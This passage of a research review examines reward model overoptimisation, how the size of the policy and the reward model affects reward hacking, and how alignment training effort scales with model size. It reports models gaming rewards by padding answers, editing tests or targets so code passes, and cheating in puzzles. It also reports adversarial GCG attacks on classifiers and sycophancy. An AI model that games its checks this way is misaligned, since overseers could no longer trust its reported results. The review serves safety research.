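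The extremal form can make the true reward fall. As optimisation continues, the policy's responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and a pattern that held in the training data may break down. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well after extra length stops improving them. OpenAI's researchers had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Gao and colleagues think this effect accounts for most of $\beta$, and they interpret the decline in $\beta$ as reward models get larger as a steady gain in robustness.

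That reading fits the reinforcement learning results, where size changed $\beta$ but left $\alpha$ nearly constant. It is still an interpretation of the curves, because the experiments didn't separately measure how unfamiliar the responses had become.

One of the paper's examples shows a weak proxy going wrong. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12M proxy picks the best answer. Out of ten samples it picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred it picks a sentence about a tornado, which raises the proxy score to 0.90 and lowers the gold score to −0.34. (Single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them.)

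Developers can also limit overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons during training and replacing the reward model. Suppose they do this $k$ times, each reward model covers an equal distance $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same. Adding up the $k$ stages gives

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the gain over a single reward model is $\beta d \log k$. Since this gain is proportional to $\beta$, a small reward model has more to gain from regular replacement than a large one at the same distance. Replacement does nothing about the losses in $\alpha$. This is a prediction from the formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

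### How much preference data?

A large reward model doesn't make up for having very little data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues say this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up.

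Reusing the same comparisons barely helped either. A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over the proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons.

The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whether the loss came from more parameters or from more data. They found only weak evidence for this. If they were right, a developer could add whichever was cheaper. Anthropic's 2022 experiments give some idea of how the two compare. On comparisons of helpfulness, doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy about twice as much as doubling its parameters.

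Aouad and colleagues asked how much $M$ comparisons can improve a policy at most, given a KL budget of $K$ nats. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two separate limits then apply.

1. **The KL budget.** The policy's gain in gold reward can't exceed $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive number $t$. Choosing the $t$ that makes this smallest gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n sampling shows why this is plausible, since the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and its KL divergence is about $\log n$.
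2. **The data.** The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of any others. On average at most $2pM$ of the known responses are relevant to a prompt, and even a policy that always found the best of them could gain no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The smaller limit decides:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, 10,000 comparisons support a KL budget of about 5.3 nats, and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%. Exceeding the KL budget risks overoptimisation.

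The formula has no term for the size of the reward model because the limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons. In this mathematical model, a larger reward model can get closer to the limit but can't pass it. The limit may be less strict for real reward models, because the mathematical model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. A real reward model learns from one good answer to recognise others, and it starts with what it learned from ordinary text. A larger one probably generalises better and has probably learned more from that text. The share $p$ represents this kind of learning only crudely.

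Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxy reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model from the Llama family. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved when picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward between datasets, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%.

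A curve based on plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. The square-root curve fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies without label noise. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better at 0.6B. So the experiments are strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for its exact form.

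The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest a thousand. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Their curve has no threshold like the one at 2,000 comparisons, although several of their datasets were about that size or smaller. Modern proxies may need fewer examples because they start from better language models. The experiments only selected among existing responses and did not train a policy.

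### Tests on human comparisons

Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, rather than using labels from a gold model. It then trained policies against one reward model and evaluated them with the other. It trained policies of every size twice, once against a 52B reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size, so comparing the two runs at the same policy size shows the effect of reward model size alone.

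Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on a 52B reward model. In every run, the reward models trained on the two halves of the data gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. In one run, their scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. The researchers concluded that larger reward models are more robust, and also found that they separated good policies from bad ones more sharply.

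The test has several weaknesses. A 52B judge may share errors with the 52B model that trained the first series, which would make that series look better than it was. The team also cut some unstable runs short. And the policies could write at most 32 tokens per response, which leaves little room for padding, one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model.

Even Anthropic's 52B reward model was easy to fool with text unlike its training data, which contained only text written by models. In one pair of responses written by Anthropic staff, it scored a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of how American presidential elections work much higher than an admission of not knowing. Reward models were also less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. That may partly be because good answers are harder to rank, but it means that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy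 improves.

The team also had crowdworkers compare versions of its final policy from different points in training. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. The team did not compare reward models of different sizes in this check.

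### Reward models larger than the policy

Newer experiments use reward models many times larger than OpenAI's 3B proxies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a single 7B policy against reward models from 7B to 72B. The 72B reward model gave the best length- and style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B reward model on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, while scores on programming tests differed by less than 1%. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

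*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies reward models that write a verdict instead of outputting a score. Each judge reads two stories written for the same prompt and answers "A" or "B". The researchers built their gold judge by training Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where readers' votes determined which story counted as better. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, and trained judges with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters to imitate those labels.

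The researchers trained two kinds of judge at each size. They trained the answer-only judge, which gives its verdict immediately, on labelled examples. They trained the thinking judge, which writes out its reasoning first, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

The researchers trained each policy with an online form of DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. At regular points in training, the gold judge compared stories from the different policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

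Larger answer-only judges kept improving a 4B policy, even when they were much larger than the policy itself. The policy's best gold rating was 1488 with a 4B judge, 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. The gap between the 4B and 14B results corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. The gains were less regular with thinking judges, and the policy's best rating was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1507) than with the 14B judge (1451).

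In a curve fitted to all the runs, doubling the judge's size adds 136 rating points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. These figures are rough because they average over 16 combinations of judge and policy, each apparently trained only once.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet training with the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points at the peak across all eight. In five of the eight, chance variation in the recorded comparisons would not easily explain the size of the lead.

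More training could also make a judge better at judging and worse at training a policy. After 250 steps, a 4B thinking judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs. After 300 steps it agreed on 82.3%, but the policy it trained was worse. In another run with a 4B thinking judge, Raychev and colleagues recorded a clear case of overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

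One possible explanation is that an accuracy score counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes affect training more than others. When a judge misranks a pair of stories, the effect on the policy's update depends on which stories they are, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. The policy's stories also change as it learns, and the accuracy test doesn't include the later ones. A thinking judge may have learned reasoning that works on Reddit stories but fails on the policy's later stories. Raychev and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they could not measure how often the judges agreed on those later stories.

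The experiment also can't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train against. The two kinds of judge differ in both how they were trained and how they answer, and either difference could explain the result.

Even on a fixed test, a larger reward model doesn't reliably do better than a smaller one from a different developer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from 0.6B to 20B on pairs of responses, one good and one designed to exploit a reward model. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each did poorly against at least one kind of attack. When the attack removed an answer's cautious wording, one 3B model chose the good response only 21% of the time and an 8B model 40%. InternLM2's 20B model did worse than another developer's 3B and 8B models on most kinds of attack. These models differ in their training data and starting points,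 so the comparison doesn't contradict the size trend within a family, but the number of parameters is a poor guide for choosing among published reward models.

### The gold reward is also a model

The synthetic experiments all use another model to score the policy. In OpenAI's riddle example, the 12M proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 samples was a sentence about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

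Overoptimisation can come from a gap between the proxy and the labels, or from a gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues measured the first but could not measure the second, which they name as the main limitation of their work. A larger reward model could close the first gap without narrowing the second.

The set-up may also exaggerate the benefit of size. OpenAI's proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture with the gold model and learned from noise-free labels. A larger proxy may be better at copying the gold model's quirks, which would raise the gold score without making answers better for people. The September 2026 experiments are less open to this objection because their gold model and proxies come from different families and they include a repeat of the test with noisy labels.

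Raychev and colleagues have a similar problem, since their gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only proxies. In one setting, with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. The gold judge cannot penalise this repetition across prompts because it compares two stories at a time. A different model, with 235B parameters, compared stories from the two kinds of training and preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. That model also belongs to the Qwen3 family, and no people judged the stories.

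A gold model generally has to be more capable than the proxies it labels for, which limits how large a proxy researchers can test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reached this limit at quite small sizes. It used an 8B gold model on a summarisation task for proxies of 1B and 1.5B, but switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for proxies of 2.8B and 3B because they required a stronger gold model. Comparing the two smaller proxies with the two larger ones therefore mixes the effect of proxy size with the effect of changing the gold model. To test reward models as capable as the best available gold model, researchers would have to go back to human labels.

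## Do larger policies exploit a reward model more?

Researchers have found no consistent trend. When they trained language models of different sizes against the same reward model, the larger policies usually ended up giving better responses, and in two comparisons they exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller ones. In other studies, larger policies sometimes exploited a flawed reward more or sooner than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of flaw the policies could exploit, the length of training and the measure the researchers used.

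### A larger policy with the same reward model

A larger policy might find a reward model's weak spots sooner, so that its gold reward would peak after less movement from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimising policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model. They got similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers take as a sign of how far a policy exploits the reward model, was also almost the same. In best-of-n sampling, the formula for KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, so gold reward began to fall at about the same number of samples for both policies. During reinforcement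 learning, the 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps.

Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on Bayesian inference, a method of updating beliefs with evidence. The starting policy is the prior belief about which responses are likely, and the reward acts as the evidence. Multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results gives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, as in the earlier calculation on overconfidence.

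Suppose one response exploits the reward model and scores 2 points more than an honest one, with $\beta = 1$. Training then multiplies the odds of the exploit over the honest response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the size of the policy. In this account, a larger policy differs only in imitating human demonstrations better. It starts with better responses and has less to gain from training, but the reward model's errors change its odds by the same factor.

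The formula assumes a KL penalty, but these runs did not use one. Gao and colleagues think the argument still applies, because in their experiments a penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

The formula also allows policy size to matter, because the final odds of an exploit depend on its starting odds. If a larger policy is more likely to produce an exploit before training, it will be more likely to produce it afterwards. Gao and colleagues warn that two policy sizes are too few to rule out a trend. They also say that neither model was powerful enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that their results may not hold for models that are.

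Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested much larger policies, from 9B to 200B, and also found that larger ones gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, so having a reward model smaller than the policy can't be the only cause.

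A small gain doesn't show exploitation, though, and this experiment had no gold reward to compare with the proxy. The larger policy may have gained less because it had less room to improve. The 9B model averaged about 32% on these tests before RLHF, which left 68 points to gain. The 200B model would have had to start at about 71% to gain the same share of its remaining points. That seems high for a model of its time, so a lack of room probably explains only part of the difference. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model also limited the gains.

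*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exploitation more directly, in policies of 7B, 14B and 32B. In its medical experiment, a weak verifier model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the policy earned reward for those the verifier credited as met. A separate reference panel then judged the same criteria. All three policies reached similar verifier scores, but the panel scored the larger ones higher. However, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size. By this measure, policies of all three sizes exploited the weak verifier, with no sign that the larger ones did so more.

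### Exploits that require ability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable policies often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Their policies were small neural networks rather than language models, and they controlled four simulations:

- cars on a highway
- social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic
- insulin doses for a patient with diabetes
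- a plane in the Atari game Riverraid

The team wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity from the one intended, and one covered only part of the road network.

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As further checks, they trained policies for longer in Riverraid, let them choose more precise actions in the traffic simulation, and gave them better information in the epidemic simulation by testing more of the population. The true reward fell as capability increased for five of the nine flawed rewards. For four of these, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these shifts phase transitions.

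In one case, a policy controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. The goal was to keep the average journey time short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. The larger ones avoided this slowdown by keeping their cars stopped on the slip road.

Some invented numbers show why that pays. Suppose 20 cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join.

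| Invented case | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey (true aim) |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges, and all 21 drive at 25 metres per second | 25 metres per second | 120 seconds |
| The car never merges, and the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second | 28.6 metres per second | 143 seconds |

The second average counts the stuck car's travel time as 1,000 seconds, the length of this imaginary simulation. Stopping one car raises the proxy reward because 20 others go faster, but the stopped car loses more time than the others save in total.

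This case is extreme because it was the only one in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. In the others, the two usually rose and fell together, but true reward could still be lower with larger networks.

Some of these results look more like competence at an incomplete task than exploitation. In the epidemic simulation, one proxy reward included public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did well on everything in its reward and lost points only on political cost, because the public might resent strict rules before an outbreak is visible.

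The insulin case is similar. The proxy rewarded low medical risk, while the true reward favored low cost to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. In the paper, an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

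Greater ability did no harm where the proxy happened to point the right way. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting little, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived for longer and so scored more points. (Some of the agents did find a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of a level.)

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Pan and colleagues' networks learned their tasks from the simulations, so their size could determine whether they could learn an exploit at all. OpenAI's policies were language models that had already learned to write fluent answers, and even a 1.2B model can pad an answer. In the Bayesian formula, extra size probably changed these models' starting odds of an exploit much less. The reward flaws also differed. A hand-written reward can contain one large loophole that increases the reward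 only if the policy can carry out the whole strategy, while a learned reward model probably has many smaller errors that are easy to find by chance.

### When the policy is also the reward model

Larger models overoptimised less when trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint.

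With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar curve, rising and then falling as the model moved further from its starting point. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further than the others, performed worse and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider one.

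The smaller models also relied more on length. For each model, the researchers took new responses and fitted the line

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length fails to explain. The left side is the reward implied by a DPO model, apart from a constant factor. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in this implied reward length alone could account for. The share was much higher in the 1B model than in the two larger ones, and it was higher at every size when the KL constraint was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, falls back on simple features of the data.

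The models could exploit more than length. Adding a length correction when training the 2.8B model did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

This experiment does not show that a larger policy is safer against a given reward model. With DPO, the 6.9B model was also a larger reward model, which may explain the benefit. The 1B model also moved further at the same settings, so the extra distance may account for part of its decline.

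### How long the training runs

Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of policy size in story writing depended on the judge. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B against 4B judges. With an answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings throughout. The 8B policy's best rating was 1736 and the 4B policy's was 1488, a difference that corresponds to the 8B policy winning about 81% of comparisons between them.

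With a thinking judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, the 8B policy again reached the highest peak but began to decline much earlier than the smaller policies. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

| Policy size | Step at which the gold rating peaked with a thinking judge | Lead of the answer-only run at its peak (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7B | near the end | 113 |
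| 4B | about 320 | 135 |
| 8B | about 130 | 302 |

The right-hand column shows that the choice of judge mattered more for larger policies. At 0.6B, the thinking judge produced a slightly better policy, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the researchers had stopped every run after 130 steps, they would have seen the 8B policy at its best and missed its later decline. The two smallest policies might also have declined with longer training. A short experiment can therefore make a large policy look safe, and a moderately long one can make a small policy look safer than a large one.

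Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their results don't identify the cause. They also apparently ran each combination only once.

Training steps are also a poor way to compare policies of different sizes, because the same number of steps can move one policy further than another. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, and in their runs the larger policy moved less per step. The 8B policy's early peak in steps therefore doesn't directly contradict their finding. Raychev and colleagues do plot the story-writing results against KL divergence, which would be the natural check, but they caution against drawing precise conclusions from these plots because earlier processing had altered some of the divergence data in ways they could not fully reconstruct.

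In the medical experiment, larger policies did not consistently reach their peak panel reward earlier. The peak came at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. The later decline was also small. The version with the highest verifier reward came from the end of training, and its panel reward was between 0.45% and 1.81% below the peak.

Longer training can also do harm where a larger network does not. One of the flawed Riverraid rewards that Pan and colleagues tested put too little weight on smooth movement. They list it among the four rewards that caused no misalignment in their overall comparison. But when they trained a policy on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

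The better way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on the type of judge. With an answer-only judge, an 8B policy and a 4B judge averaged 1645 over the five best points of the run, compared with 1513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With a thinking judge, the 8B policy and 4B judge did worse, averaging 1402 compared with 1488. Each result comes from a single run, and combinations with the same total number of parameters don't necessarily cost the same to train.

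### Four ways to compare the same two runs

Researchers with the same data can disagree about whether a larger policy exploits a reward model more. The scores below are invented, and proxy and gold reward are assumed to share a scale.

| Invented run | Gold reward at start | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at end | Proxy reward at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
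| Large policy | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The large policy ends with a higher gold reward than the small one, 1.2 against 0.9, although training raised its gold reward by only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the small policy. The final gap between proxy and gold reward is 0.6 for both. After its peak, gold reward falls by 0.4 for the large policy and by only 0.1 for the small one. The large policy therefore appears to exploit the reward model more if exploitation is measured by this decline, but not if it is measured by the final gap, and it is still the better policy by final quality.

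The published results also measure different things. Hou and colleagues measured the gain, which can shrink without any exploitation. Gao and colleagues also reported the gap, and found that it barely changed with policy size. The high ratings of large policies under an answer-only judge reflect final quality. Large models probably write better stories even before this training, so the ratings alone can't show whether large policies exploited the judge less. The early decline of the 8B policy is better evidence of exploitation, at least with that judge.

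Whether larger policies exploit a reward model more can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. In the medical comparison, the verifier's scores were similar at every size but the panel's scores rose with size, so the gap between them was smaller for larger policies. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected differed little across sizes.

### Cheating on coding tasks

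Researchers can measure exploitation more directly in programming tasks, because they can often count how many times a model cheats. The reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. A model can earn it by solving the problem, but sometimes also by altering the tests or writing code that works only on those tests. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in it.

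In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task in which they could detect every such case. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. It could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on the edited test, and the true reward checks the answer against the original problem. Training uses only the proxy, apart from a small reward for correct formatting.

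Size did not predict which models learned to cheat. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The others, including 7B and 8B models, got better at the actual task.

The pattern changed when the researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. These results suggest that larger models may be more susceptible, although Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

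The small models' resistance to cheating also depended on the data. The researchers made datasets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. After training on any of these, Llama 3.2 3B cheated about 80% of the time. The 5% dataset contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the model cheated more because the proportion of cheats was higher, not because it saw more of them. The size difference at 1.2% is therefore weak evidence about other proportions.

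In another run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers removed all the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning. The model then almost never cheated, and it solved about 78% of the problems. The policy size and the flaw in the reward were unchanged. This fits the Bayesian account, in which an exploit's starting probability matters as well as its reward.

Models of similar size also differed when the researchers tested them on HumanEval, with some of the tests visible and the rest hidden. After training on the number task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 38% and Qwen3-8B in 17%. Khalifa and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models and those specialised in code are more vulnerable. The HumanEval figures can't support the claim about larger models, because all three models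 have 7B or 8B parameters, and they support the claim about code models only weakly.

Studies of commercial models usually compare them by capability, since companies rarely publish parameter counts. *SpecBench* (2026) found that less capable coding agents, measured by MMLU score, tended to hack more. Hacking also became more severe as programs got longer, with the worst gap on its measure of hacking rising from 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code to 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. If developers give their most capable agents the longest tasks, as seems likely, the two effects would push hacking in opposite directions.

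*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. However, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some solutions that could be considered correct. The paper cautions that hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than become rarer overall. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but an observation of one model doesn't establish a trend with size.

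*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to the idea that harder tasks cause more hacking. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five difficulty levels, with ways to cheat built into each game. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder, though each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs.

Model sizes are hard to compare on a fixed set of tasks because the same problem is harder for a small model. The small model may cheat more often because it can't find an honest solution, and a larger model might cheat just as often on problems at the limit of its ability. A fairer test would give each model problems that it solves honestly at the same rate and then compare how often they cheat.

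## Does a larger model take more training to align?

A larger model usually needs fewer training examples to correct a given failure, but each example takes more computing power to process. In the few experiments that measure this, which cover only a handful of failures, the computing power needed to reach a fixed safety standard mostly grew with model size, though more slowly than model size did. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, it is still unclear whether the required computing power grows faster or slower than model size.

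### Effort as a power of size

Canale treats each type of failure separately and assumes that the training needed to correct it is a power of model size:

$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

Here $B$ is the effort needed to bring the failure rate below a chosen limit, $N$ is the number of parameters, $a$ sets the overall level and $\alpha$ sets how fast the effort grows. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the overoptimisation formulas.)

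Canale compares the effort with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. For a model ten times larger, the budget grows 10-fold. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the effort grows only about 4-fold, so its share of the budget falls to about 40% of what it was. With $\alpha = 1.15$, the effort grows about 14-fold and its share rises by about 41%. With $\alpha = 1$, the share stays the same.

The threshold of 1 depends on which budget alignment training is compared with. If a developer also increases the pretraining text in proportion to model size, pretraining compute grows with the square of the size, and alignment training's share of it would fall for any exponent below 2.

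The answer also depends on whether one counts compute or examples. Processing one example takes compute roughly proportional to $N$, so the compute exponent is the example exponent plus 1. A compute exponent below 1 therefore means that larger models need fewer examples.

When a developer has several failures to correct, the correction whose effort grows fastest with model size eventually makes up most of the total. As an invented example, suppose two corrections each take 1% of the budget for a small model, and their effort grows with exponents of 0.6 and 1.15. For a model a thousand times larger, the first takes about 0.06% of the budget and the second about 2.8%. The total rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the exponents average less than 1. Adding the shares assumes that correcting one failure doesn't help correct the other.

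### Training classifiers to resist attacks

The best data on how training effort varies with model size come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They turned Pythia models into classifiers that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. They then attacked the classifiers with GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of a text and used the classifier's gradients to repeatedly change them until it gave the wrong answer.

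Without training against such attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12B model less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7B model than against a 124M model.

The researchers then used adversarial training. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more compute in total.

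Larger models also applied what they had learned more widely. After training against attacks that add text to the end of a prompt, they resisted most attacks that inserted text 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model learned to resist attacks that add text at the beginning.

Attacking a larger model also takes more compute, because the attacker has to run the model repeatedly. Larger Pythia models also withstood more rounds of attack, though the number hardly varied with size in the Qwen2.5 family. Even so, the attacker had the advantage at every size tested. On the spam task, when a defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute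 than attack if the trend continues.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5B, 3B and 7B parameters and found that size helped more against some types of attack than others.

### The first measured exponent

Canale used the published data from these experiments to estimate $\alpha$, and publicly registered the analysis method before looking at the results. Models had to reach an attack success rate of at most 10% while keeping accuracy on ordinary text within 2 points of its starting value. Across eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, the compute needed to do this on the spam task grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The smallest model needed about 0.3% of its pretraining compute and the largest about 0.03%.

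Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although one was too uncertain to classify. The spam exponent also stayed below 1 with stricter and looser limits on the attack's success rate.

However, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest 5, to spend similar compute on each, and strengthened the attack gradually over those rounds. The small models therefore trained longer against weak attacks, which probably overstated the compute needed to protect them and understated the exponent. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the interval for those four alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

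The estimate also assumes an attack with a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't include the extra training needed to keep up with an attacker who uses more steps. And it applies only to training against GCG. When the models trained against random tokens instead, no model of any size met the standard, so there was no exponent to estimate.

### Correcting Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B

For a second preregistered study, Canale ran the training, using the same method at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. It covered three failures:

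- **False answers.** The model chooses between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, and training teaches it the true one.
- **Risky stated dispositions.** The questions ask, for example, whether the model would like to run a small country. Training teaches it to decline power and wealth and to accept correction.
- **Sycophancy.** A user describes themselves and gives an opinion before asking a question. Training teaches the model to give the answer it gave without that introduction.

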